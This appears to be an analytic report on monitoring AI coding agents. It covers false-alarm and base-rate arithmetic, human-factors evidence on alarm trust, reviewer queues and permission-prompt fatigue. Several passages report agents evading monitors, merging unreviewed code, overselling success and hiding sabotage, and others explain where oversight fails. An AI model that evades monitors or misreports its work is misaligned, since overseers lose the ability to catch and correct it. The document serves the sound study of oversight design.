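Gemini had one false alarm in 35 honest failures, and Kezendirane reports a 95% interval of 1% to 15% for that rate. The true rate could therefore be close to the middle band's 1% or much higher. Assume the 64% detection rate from the same test and one unsafe session in 1,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, precision would be about 6% and an operator would face 100 false alarms a day. At 15%, precision would fall to about 0.4% and false alarms would rise to 1,500 a day.

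A small test with no false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. The small Llama monitor flagged none of the 35 honest failures under one prompt, but a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would produce that result about one time in 20. A team would need about 3,000 safe sessions in a row without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, as the wide band requires.

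A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong source. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, and none ranked the new sessions better than chance. One of the same designs had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second benchmark. Precision also depends on the mix of safe sessions. For their detector with 7.6% precision, changing only the share of safe sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states formally that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a team cannot in general carry them over from one agent to another.

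### How common unsafe sessions are

The example assumes one unsafe session in 1,000. Evidence from real use suggests the rate may be higher for coding agents if "unsafe" is defined broadly. In 2026, researchers used language models to judge 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. They looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which the agent reports more success than the record supports. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe evasion, such as merging unreviewed code into a project's main branch, and 1.8% contained severe overselling.

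At a base rate of 2%, the same monitor would raise about 280 alerts a day in the middle band, and 65% of them would be real, compared with 8% at the earlier base rate. If one company used the software to detect skipped reviews and another used it to detect stolen customer data, the second could get a much higher share of false alarms, because stolen data is presumably far rarer.

The 1.9% is itself a count of alerts, so it needs correcting for the judge's errors. If a judge flags a share f of sessions, then f = πH + (1 − π)F, and solving for the base rate gives

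π = (f − F) / (H − F).

Suppose the judge detects 80% of severe cases and the flagged share is 1.9%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the true base rate is 1.8%. If the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the true base rate is only 0.5%. To keep false alarms low, a second model argued against every severe finding and overturned the weak ones. Still, when severe cases are this rare, even a judge that looks very accurate can be wrong about most of the cases it flags.

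The rate also varies across users, so the average of 1.9% may describe almost no one's actual traffic. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had written detailed review rules that the agent could break. Many other sessions had no review step to evade.

Base rates also change as agents improve. If better training halved the number of unsafe sessions in the example from ten a day to five, the middle band's precision would drop from 8% to 4%. Operators would trust the monitor less even though the company was safer.

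### False alarms per what?

A false-alarm rate can depend heavily on its denominator, which may be readings, actions, sessions, hours or something else. For example, in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) built a model to predict when a driver would take over from a driver-assistance system while closing on the vehicle ahead. The model produced a score every quarter of a second, for up to three seconds, in each of 1,887 such approaches.

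Wang and Zhou set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of the quarter-second intervals. On drivers the model hadn't seen, 5.3% of intervals had a false alarm. But with the same threshold, 10.0% of the approaches in which nobody took over had at least one. When they set the 5% target for whole approaches instead, 5.3% of those approaches had a false alarm, and the system detected 48% of takeovers, compared with 57% under the interval-based target. A reader comparing two systems with advertised false-alarm rates of 5% would think the interval-based one was the better detector, when it detected more takeovers only because its band was narrower.

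The approaches averaged about nine intervals each. If false alarms had occurred independently in each interval, nearly 40% of approaches would have contained one. Only 10% did, so the alarms came in bursts, as blocks do when a coding agent repeats an attempt. Converting the rate per interval into the rate per approach, or the reverse, requires knowing how strongly the readings are correlated.

As Wang and Zhou note, neither figure is a rate per hour of driving, which a driver would want to know. The study sampled only moments when the car was closing on another, so 5.3% can't be multiplied by the 14,400 quarter-seconds in an hour to get 763 false alarms. An hourly figure would require recordings of continuous driving.

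Monitors for coding agents have the same problem. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per command, and each session contains 100 commands. If the false alarms are independent, 9.5% of safe sessions will contain at least one, and a company with 10,000 sessions a day will have about 950 interrupted. If a false alarm on one command always comes with false alarms on every other command in the session, the figure is 0.1%, or ten sessions a day. Real sessions fall between these two cases. Longer sessions also produce more false alarms, so a company that gives its agents longer tasks will see the rate per session rise even if the threshold stays the same.

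The band also includes the rule that turns verdicts on actions into a verdict on a session. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* requires one action that the auditor labels malicious or three that it labels suspicious.

The same false alarms can sound trivial or serious depending on how they are expressed. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested a language-model auditor on logs from an energy system, with 18 stretches that contained attacks and 180 that didn't. The auditor caught 14 attacks and raised five false alarms. Those five amount to 2.8% of the harmless stretches, 26% of all alerts, or one false alarm every six days. The last figure is the most useful to the person on duty, and the paper reports it as a measure of how much reviewing people would have to do. The auditor's precision, the share of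 its alerts that were real attacks, was 74%, but that figure depends on one stretch in 11 being an attack. If only one in 1,000 were, precision would be below 3% at the same detection and false alarm rates.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Many people who design safety systems would choose the narrow band in the 10,000-session example. A false alarm takes a reviewer about two minutes, while a miss may mean losing a customer database. The narrow band adds 570 false alarms for each extra unsafe session it catches, which is 19 hours of review. If an average unsafe session does more damage than 19 hours of a reviewer's time is worth, the narrow band is the better choice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general form of this calculation, in which the base rate, d′ and the ratio of costs to benefits determine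 the best criterion.

The arithmetic is sound, but the table counts an unsafe session as caught as soon as the monitor raises an alert. A session is caught only if somebody looks at the alert, recognises the problem and acts in time, so the table's 9.7 catches a day are only opportunities to catch an unsafe session.

Let r be the chance that an operator responds correctly to a real alert, which may differ between bands. Operators stop 9.7r unsafe sessions a day with the narrow band and 9r with the middle band, so they stop more with the narrow band only if its r is more than 9/9.7, or about 93%, of the middle band's. If reading 509 alerts a day instead of 109 makes operators even 8% less likely to recognise a real one, whether from fatigue or lack of time, narrowing the band lets more unsafe sessions through. Compared with the wide band, r would have to fall by about 28% before the narrow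 band lost its advantage.

Limited staff can use up that margin even if operators lose no skill. Suppose the operators can examine 100 alerts a day and take them in the order they arrive. Under the narrow band they reach about a fifth of the alerts and find 1.9 unsafe sessions. Under the middle band they find 8.3, and under the wide band they find all 7 that it flags. If they instead sort the alerts by score and examine the highest 100, the narrow band does about as well as the middle one, since the top 100 alerts are nearly the same in both. Sorting works for reviews after the fact, but not for approval requests that hold up an agent until someone answers, because the operator doesn't know what will arrive later in the day.

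In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review when they have plenty of time. They gave 25 people complete records of research projects, some of which the researcher had deliberately corrupted. The auditors had 90 minutes of working time for each record, AI assistance and the means to rerun experiments. Over 104 audits their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which is compatible with guessing. At a flagging threshold of 54% suspicion, they caught 51% of the corrupted projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the sound ones. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 73%. The best AI models probably did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74, but the difference from the human auditors is uncertain.

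Operators reviewing the middle band's alerts with the first of those pairs of error rates would confirm 4.6 of the nine real alerts each day, along with 31 false ones. Narrowing the band would add less than 0.4 confirmed catches a day. At 90 minutes a review, each extra catch would take roughly 1,700 hours of review instead of 19. This is close to a worst case, because an expert had worked to hide the corruption, whereas most alerts about coding agents concern a single visible command. But the auditors had an advantage over operators because they knew that about half the records were corrupt. An operator who knows that 98% of alerts are false has good reason to dismiss a doubtful one.

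Passing the alerts to another AI system doesn't guarantee a competent response either. A second check's value depends on its own ratio of H to F. If that ratio is 10 among the alerts it receives, it raises the middle band's precision from 8% to 47%. If it only repeats the first check's reports, the ratio is 1 and the precision doesn't change. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found something close to this when an AI auditor reviewed the work of a chain of other agents, under a prompt that allowed it to report no defect. In chains of Claude models, the auditor blamed an agent in 62.6% of the clean episodes in which an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the episodes with a real defect. It made almost no accusations of its own, so it added little where the earlier agents had flagged nothing.

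An automatic block stops the action whether or not anyone understands why. This makes the case for a narrow band stronger for a guardrail that blocks than for a monitor that reports, provided that a mistaken block does little harm and the agent can finish the job another way. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode still blocks some actions it should allow and allows some it should block. There, the advantage ends when repeated blocks trigger an approval request, because the outcome then depends on the developer again.

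## How alerts affect an operator who has other work

The narrow band in the 10,000-session example beats the middle band only if operators respond to its real alerts nearly as well as they would to the middle band's. Psychologists have tested how false alarms and misses change people's responses, mostly by asking pilots and students to steer something on a screen while an imperfect alarm monitored something else. The alarms covered only a few gauges or aircraft tracks, and the researchers decided in advance which errors the alarms would make. None of the experiments described here used a language model, but the participants had much the same problem as a developer whose coding agent is running in another window.

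### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on a monitor in two ways. *Compliance* is the operator's readiness to act when the monitor alerts, and *reliance* is the readiness to leave the process unchecked when the monitor is silent. Meyer, a human-factors researcher, drew this distinction in papers published in 2001 and 2004, and other researchers derived two predictions from it.

False alarms reduce compliance. Operators who learn that alerts are often false will respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce reliance, because once operators learn that problems can occur without an alert, they will keep checking the raw data, such as the gauges or the agent's log, and do their other work less well.

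If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alarms would not affect reliance. An operator whose monitor gave false alarms but never missed an event could ignore the process completely between alerts. Likewise, an operator whose monitor missed events but never gave a false alarm would respond immediately to every alert.

Moving a threshold changes the rates of both misses and false alarms, so its effect on the operator's other work is hard to predict. Suppose an operator under a wide band gets almost no alerts but checks the agent's log 60 times an hour, for five seconds each time. A narrower band misses less, so the operator checks only ten times an hour and saves 250 seconds. If each alert takes ten seconds to handle, the narrower band frees time for other work only if it raises fewer than 25 alerts an hour.

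### False alarms against misses

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an early test by Dixon and Wickens. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft on ten missions while watching its gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group's alarm also gave five false alarms, a second group's missed five failures, a third group had a perfect alarm, and a fourth had none. False alarms hurt gauge monitoring, and misses hurt the other tasks. Both results matched the predictions.

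Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, describe the results of the same experiment as less clear-cut. False alarms appeared to reduce reliance as well, but the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to show whether they did. In a follow-up that tracked eye movements, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention from their other tasks towards the gauges, an effect expected only from misses.

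Dixon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that exposed each person to many more errors. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting cursor centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its permitted range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials, and a spoken alert was supposed to announce this each time. The researchers told participants which kind of error their alarm would make.

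| Alarm | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms | Participants' d′ | Response time when the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

(With no alarm, the time is for the matching failures.)

The predicted effects were clearly separate for misses. Participants with the miss-prone alarm agreed with every alert and responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm, so misses didn't reduce their compliance. They didn't trust the alarm's silence, though, and caught 95% of the failures it missed. Checking so closely also led them to report a failure on 18% of the trials in which the gauge was fine and the alarm was correctly silent, compared with 7% for participants with the perfect alarm.

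False alarms did more damage. Participants whose alarm gave false alerts took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect alarm, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no alarm at all. They still acted on 93% of true alerts. If operators in the 10,000-session example acted on 93% of the narrow band's true alerts and all of the middle band's, they would stop almost exactly the same number of unsafe sessions with either band. But 56% of the alerts in this experiment were true, compared with 2% of the narrow band's, so operators would have far more reason to ignore the narrow band's alerts.

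Dixon and colleagues measured steering at the start of each trial, before any failure or alert. Participants whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure had no need to look at the gauge during this period. Surprisingly, their mean tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for participants with the miss-prone alarm, though this difference could be due to chance. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131, but the printed figures and the text disagree about which group did better. False alarms apparently reduced reliance as well as compliance.

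Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The frequency of alerts may itself disrupt attention. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the alarm is generally bad and stop distinguishing between its two kinds of error. Or participants may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

The third reason deserves weight because this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start. Checking the gauge before the alarm would be sensible preparation, even for someone who trusted the silence completely. But Dixon and colleagues point out that participants responded more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster. They also found the same poor steering in trials where the alarm stayed silent, though each participant in this group had only eight of those. Although participants had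 shifted their attention to the gauge, they still accepted the alarm's silence as correct 92% of the time, about as often as people with a perfect alarm.

### When a narrower band helps

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of changing an alert's threshold, which reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Student pilots did a similar steering task while a small display showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were going to pass too close. The pilots had to spot these and choose which way to send them, with help from an imperfect alert.

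Twelve pilots took part in each experiment. In the first, the alert gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses across 80 aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it gave 16 false alarms and four misses. The alert separated dangerous aircraft from safe ones about equally well in both experiments, with a d′ of 1.3 and 1.5, so the main difference was the width of the band.

The narrower band helped with both tasks. Mean tracking error fell by 11%, from 274 to 245, and the pilots' own sensitivity (d′) in spotting conflicts rose from 1.9 to 3.4. The cry-wolf effect was small, slowing responses by about a second when steering was easy or when the pilots had a graded alert instead of an on-off one. With the on-off alert, both compliance and reliance were higher under the narrower band.

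The gain in d′ is far larger than the slight improvement in the alert could explain, and Wickens and Colcombe call it partly unexplained. They suggest that pilots who waited longer saw more of the aircraft's path and so judged it more easily. The comparison is also between two separate groups of 12 people. Colcombe adds in the dissertation behind the paper, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (2006), that the pilots in the two experiments divided their gaze between the displays in the same way. So if the narrower band freed attention for steering, it did not do so by letting pilots look at the steering display more.

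The two sets of results don't conflict, because the studies changed the alarm in different ways. Dixon and colleagues added 32 false alarms to an alarm that already caught everything, which made steering worse. Wickens and Colcombe added six false alarms but also removed six misses, and this came with better steering. Narrowing a wide band is usually like the second case at first. Once few misses are left to remove, as in the final narrowing in the 10,000-session example, it becomes more like the first.

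Wickens and Colcombe give a similar warning about their own results. About 70% of their narrower band's alerts were correct, but the share can be well below half where dangerous events are rare, and they expect the cry-wolf effect to be stronger there. The same would apply to most monitors of AI agents.

### What an interruption costs

A false alarm takes time even if the operator dismisses it correctly, because they have to leave their current task, examine the alert, return to the task and remember where they left off. At the earlier estimate of two minutes per review, 100 false alarms would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If getting back into the interrupted work takes another minute each time, the total is five hours.

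How hard it is to resume work after an interruption depends on the task. Colcombe's review of earlier research gives the example of a checklist, which is easy to resume if the person marks the place. A car, by contrast, drifts while the driver attends to something else. Interruptions can also make people forget what they were holding in mind, which disrupts work that depends on memory. In one study she describes, interruptions did more harm to tasks with a heavier memory load. In another, telling people to rehearse the details during the interruption did not help when the interruption itself was demanding.

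She tested this in two more experiments with pilots, using the traffic display and its narrower band. Instead of steering, the pilots worked out the differences between three pairs of numbers, for heading, altitude and airspeed, and spoke the answers ten seconds later. Twelve pilots heard the numbers one after another, and another twelve saw them all on the screen for ten seconds.

Pilots who heard the numbers gave 86% correct answers, compared with 98% for those who saw them. They were also worse at spotting dangerous aircraft, with a d′ of 2.6 instead of 3.7. Being able to look at the numbers again evidently helped with both tasks. Both groups responded more slowly to alerts that came late in a calculation. For the pilots with the numbers on screen, the mean response time was 4.9 seconds when the alert came early, 6.4 in the middle and 11.2 near the end. Colcombe thinks the pilots deliberately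 finished the calculation first. Both experiments used the same threshold, so they show how interruptions affect performance but not how that effect changes with the width of the band.

A slow response can therefore mean that the operator is finishing other work and still trusts the monitor. A company that measured only response times could confuse being busy with losing trust, and narrowing or widening the band would not fix a delay caused by other work.

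Sound makes an alert harder to ignore, which can help operators respond but can also disrupt their other work. With the wider band in the cockpit experiments, spoken alerts improved the detection of conflicts and didn't affect steering. With the narrower band, pilots responded to spoken alerts in 8.9 seconds, compared with 9.5 for a coloured border, but their tracking error was about 5% higher with spoken alerts. Both differences were on the edge of statistical significance. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that sounds leave the eyes free for other work when alerts are infrequent, but that frequent sounds draw attention away from that work. Spoken alerts also worked less well than coloured ones when the pilots were listening to numbers, because the alerts and the numbers competed for the same kind of attention.

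In one study that Colcombe reviews, interruptions did least harm between two parts of a task. In another, more frequent interruptions could even improve performance, perhaps because people planned their work better. A guardrail that holds up a dangerous command can't always wait for a natural break in the operator's work, but a monitor that reviews finished sessions usually can, so it could send its alerts together at that point.

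### Is an unreliable alarm worse than none?

In a widely cited 2007 analysis, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an alarm must be to help the person using it. As Schuler describes their method, they collected 35 results from 20 studies, compared people's performance with an imperfect alarm to performance without one, and fitted a line relating the difference to the alarm's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, below which people did better without the alarm. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation, so other features of the tasks and alarms mattered at least as much.

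The 95% confidence interval ran from 65% to 75%, according to Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), who tested the claim in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*. They gave 65 students three tasks at once: steering a cursor, managing fuel tanks and watching four engine gauges. Four groups had a gauge alarm that gave no false alarms but missed some failures, and a fifth group had no alarm. Each student worked for three ten-minute blocks with 16 failures in each.

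| Share of failures the alarm caught | Failures detected by person and alarm together |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% |
| 69% | 91% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 88% | 93% |
| 94% | 96% |

Even the worst alarm, which was just below the supposed limit, raised detection by 17 percentage points, but it didn't save any attention. Students with this alarm came to look at the gauges as much as those with none. Their steering declined over the half hour while everyone else's improved, and by the last block all five groups steered about equally well. Onnasch and colleagues take this as partial support for a limit near 70%, since the alarm stopped sparing people the checking it was meant to replace. They also warn that people may not be able to keep up that much checking for more than half an hour.

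The test could not have refuted the claim, because 69% lies inside the confidence interval. The two sides also measured reliability differently. Onnasch and colleagues used the share of failures that the alarm caught, while Dixon and colleagues used the share of all trials on which their alarm was right, whether it sounded or stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone alarm was 60% reliable by their own measure, but it caught only eight of 40 failures, which would make it 20% reliable by the other.

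The difference becomes extreme when unsafe events are rare. The middle band in the 10,000-session example classifies 99% of sessions correctly, even though most of its alerts are false. A monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% correctly. Both would easily pass a 70% test. The 70% figure comes from experiments in which failures were common, often half of all trials, so a company can't use it to decide whether a monitor for its agents is worth having. The company would need to know the detection rate and alert precision separately.

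### Why a quiet monitor also reduces checking

An alarm that almost never errs creates a different problem, which researchers call *complacency*. Operators may stop checking altogether and overlook the rare event the alarm misses. Colcombe's review says the danger is greatest the first time the alarm misses something, because until then the operator has had no reason to check.

Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo with monitoring aids that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People were worse at detecting the failures an aid missed when the aid was more reliable, and they did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. In several other studies, people adjusted their checking quite well to the reliability of their aid, so complacency is not inevitable. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to multiple-task load, in which other work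 competes with checking for the operator's attention.

The gauge experiment shows a similar pattern, though Onnasch and colleagues did not calculate it this way. If the students responded whenever their alarm went off, those with the least reliable alarm caught about 70% of the failures it missed, close to the 73% that people caught with no alarm, while those with the most reliable alarm caught only about a third. The last figure is rough because that alarm missed only one failure per student in each block.

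The most reliable alarm still gave the best overall result because it left so little for the students to catch. Wickens and Dixon also found across their studies that people and alarms together did better as the alarms became more reliable, even if the people became less watchful. Complacency therefore doesn't justify making a monitor worse, but it is a reason to doubt plans that rely on the operator to catch whatever the monitor misses.

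Some apparent complacency may be a fair judgement about how best to spend time. In the 10,000-session example, the wide band misses three unsafe sessions a day among almost 10,000 that raise no alert. An operator who checked 50 of those sessions a day, and judged them all correctly, would find an unsafe one about once every two months. Few people with other work would keep that up. With the narrow band, finding one would take almost two years.

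As these figures show, the prediction that misses make operators watch more closely holds only if operators find out about the misses. Dixon and colleagues told participants what errors to expect and flashed the screen green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was right. Onnasch and colleagues gave no such feedback, but their students could see the four gauges at a glance. When a monitor misses an unsafe session by a coding agent, there may be no sign of it for months, if ever. A monitor with a wide band that misses a lot can look the same to an operator as a reliable monitor with nothing to report, and the operator may trust it just as much. The problem is harder still if a once-reliable monitor slowly gets worse.

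### The cry-wolf effect in the control room

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for the cry-wolf effect is weaker. In a field study of air traffic controllers published in 2009, Wickens and colleagues found little sign of it. A lack of false alarms probably doesn't explain this result, since Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of the alarms may be false in some of the systems that warn controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

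Four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler describes, suggest an explanation. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, they could not check whether an alarm was real, and many of those with low-precision alarms ignored nearly all of them. In the second, participants could look up the true state of the plant, and they ignored far fewer alarms. The number stayed low in the third, when checking took more effort. In the fourth, the researchers made the participants' other task harder, and people began to ignore alarms again.

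Controllers are closer to the second group than the first. They can see the traffic on their own displays and judge for themselves whether two aircraft are too close. They are also trained professionals responsible for real aircraft, while most laboratory participants are students who have used the alarm for an hour or two. Either difference could explain the result. Nobody can vary the false-alarm rate or the workload in a working control room to find out which one matters, so the field study doesn't rule out the effect on a much busier day.

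Schuler's meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, found that when alarms were less precise, people followed them blindly less often and checked them more often. Likewise, when the absence of an alarm was a less reliable sign that all was well, people trusted it blindly less often and checked more. A drop in blind compliance is not always harmful, because an operator who checks a doubtful alert before acting is slower but may make a better decision, as the pilots with the narrower band may have done.

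The main danger arises when operators can't check alerts or don't have time to. Some people then match their response rate to the alarm's precision, acting on about 70% of alerts if 70% are real. If they choose which alerts to act on at random, they will be right on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they acted on every alert. With the middle band's precision of 8%, matching would mean acting on fewer than one of its nine real alerts a day, on average. Ignoring every alert in that band would give the highest share of correct responses but stop no unsafe sessions.

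How easily an operator can check an alert depends on what it is about. A developer alerted to a command that deletes branches can look at the list of branches and decide in seconds, much as a controller can look at the traffic. The research records in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues were far harder to judge, even with plenty of time. With alerts like these, the operator is closer to the participants who couldn't check at all, and a low-precision monitor is more likely to produce the cry-wolf effect. Showing the relevant evidence beside the alert should help if the operator's other work leaves time to read it.

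## How the number of alerts affects the quality of review

*Review capacity* is the number of alerts the available operators can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes, which is longer than the two minutes assumed earlier but far shorter than the 90 minutes in the sabotage study. In the 10,000-session example, reviewing the narrow band's 509 alerts would then take about 85 operator-hours a day, the middle band's 109 would take about 18, and the wide band's 17 would take about three.

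Three reviewers who each have six hours a day for alerts can review 108 alerts a day. The wide band would leave them free for most of the day, the middle band would produce one more alert a day than they can review, and the narrow band would need 15 reviewers.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Backlogs form well before the average number of alerts reaches reviewers' capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. Reviewers need spare time after a busy hour to catch up, and they can't save unused time from a quiet morning for an afternoon rush. The closer they work to capacity, the longer each backlog lasts, until the next rush arrives before they have cleared the last one.

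Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer. Suppose alerts arrive at random, reviews take S minutes on average with a wide spread (an exponential distribution), and the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time. On average there are ρ/(1 − ρ) alerts ahead of a new one, including any under review, so the mean wait is

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ).

With ten-minute reviews, the wait for a review is ten minutes if the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 90 minutes at 90% and 16.5 hours at 99%. Near capacity, halving the reviewer's spare time roughly doubles the wait.

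Three reviewers who share one queue do better because each alert goes to whoever is free first. The longer formula for this case gives the following waits.

| Alerts a day | Share of capacity in use | Mean wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 50% | under 2 minutes |
| 86 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 97 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 103 | 95% | about 1 hour |
| 107 | 99% | more than 5 hours |

Increasing the number of alerts from 97 to 107 a day raises the mean wait from under half an hour to most of a working day. These are long-run averages, and a queue so close to capacity can take months to reach its average. Waits would be longer if alerts came in bursts, as they do from coding agents. At the middle band's 109 alerts a day, the queue never stops growing, so the wait has no long-run average. A fourth reviewer would cut the mean wait to about five minutes, because each reviewer would then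 be free for about a quarter of the time and could take new alerts sooner.

If an alert waits five hours for review, an unsafe session can continue to do damage during that time or, if a guardrail is holding the action, the agent sits idle. Reviewers can also work faster to reduce the wait. To get through the narrow band's 509 alerts in a combined 18 hours, three people would have to spend about two minutes on each instead of ten, and they would probably miss things they would otherwise have caught.

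### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Developers who approve an agent's commands one at a time work even faster. They tend to answer in seconds because each prompt holds up their own project. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects approval fatigue with the developer's double role as the person who wants the agent to finish the task and the person who is supposed to stop it when it goes wrong.

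In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

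The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Testers did worse on those 116, where a second check was most needed, than on the commands the classifier blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

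Fatigue may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain most of the failures, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The drop may also have occurred because the testers who had answered 50 prompts were the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position.

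Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had less to lose than working developers, since neither the code nor the computer was theirs. An independent replication that used different commands and reported both error rates would be much stronger evidence. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

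Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and probably did different work in each. It also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

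### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9%. By that standard, users reject too many commands, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds about the task.

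Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. But people reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files. A test of whether people read the prompts has to include a command that an attentive reader would reject, as the study of 1,053 testers did.

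Users' changes to their settings are more direct evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. These users replaced the narrow band they were given with a very wide one, so a company that counts only the prompts it sends will overestimate how much people review.

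*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. People publish such reports because something went wrong, so the reports can't show how often unchecked agents do harm.

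### The argument that more escalation can reduce safety

As the 10,000-session example showed, a small loss of attention can cancel the benefit of a narrower band. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a general argument about coding agents and credits the main ideas to earlier work. The argument has four premises:

1. Every request uses some of the reviewer's attention, including requests about harmless actions.
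2. After enough requests, the reviewer becomes more likely to approve a dangerous action.
3. When a monitor with a narrower band sends more requests, the additional ones have lower risk scores and are less often dangerous.
4. At some point, the dangerous actions that a tired reviewer lets through outnumber the extra ones that the additional requests bring to the reviewer.

Beyond that point, a narrower band makes the system less safe. The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third should hold for any monitor whose scores are a reasonable guide to risk. The tester study partly supports the second. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, because reviewers could tire without tiring enough to cancel the benefit of seeing more alerts.

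Turan used a simulation to show how this could happen. It covers 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action was

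r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, but is catching only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
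|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as a larger share of actions is escalated, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked, 5 to letting through one that needed approval, and 1 to a false alarm. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, the best policy for the same monitor was instead to escalate almost everything.

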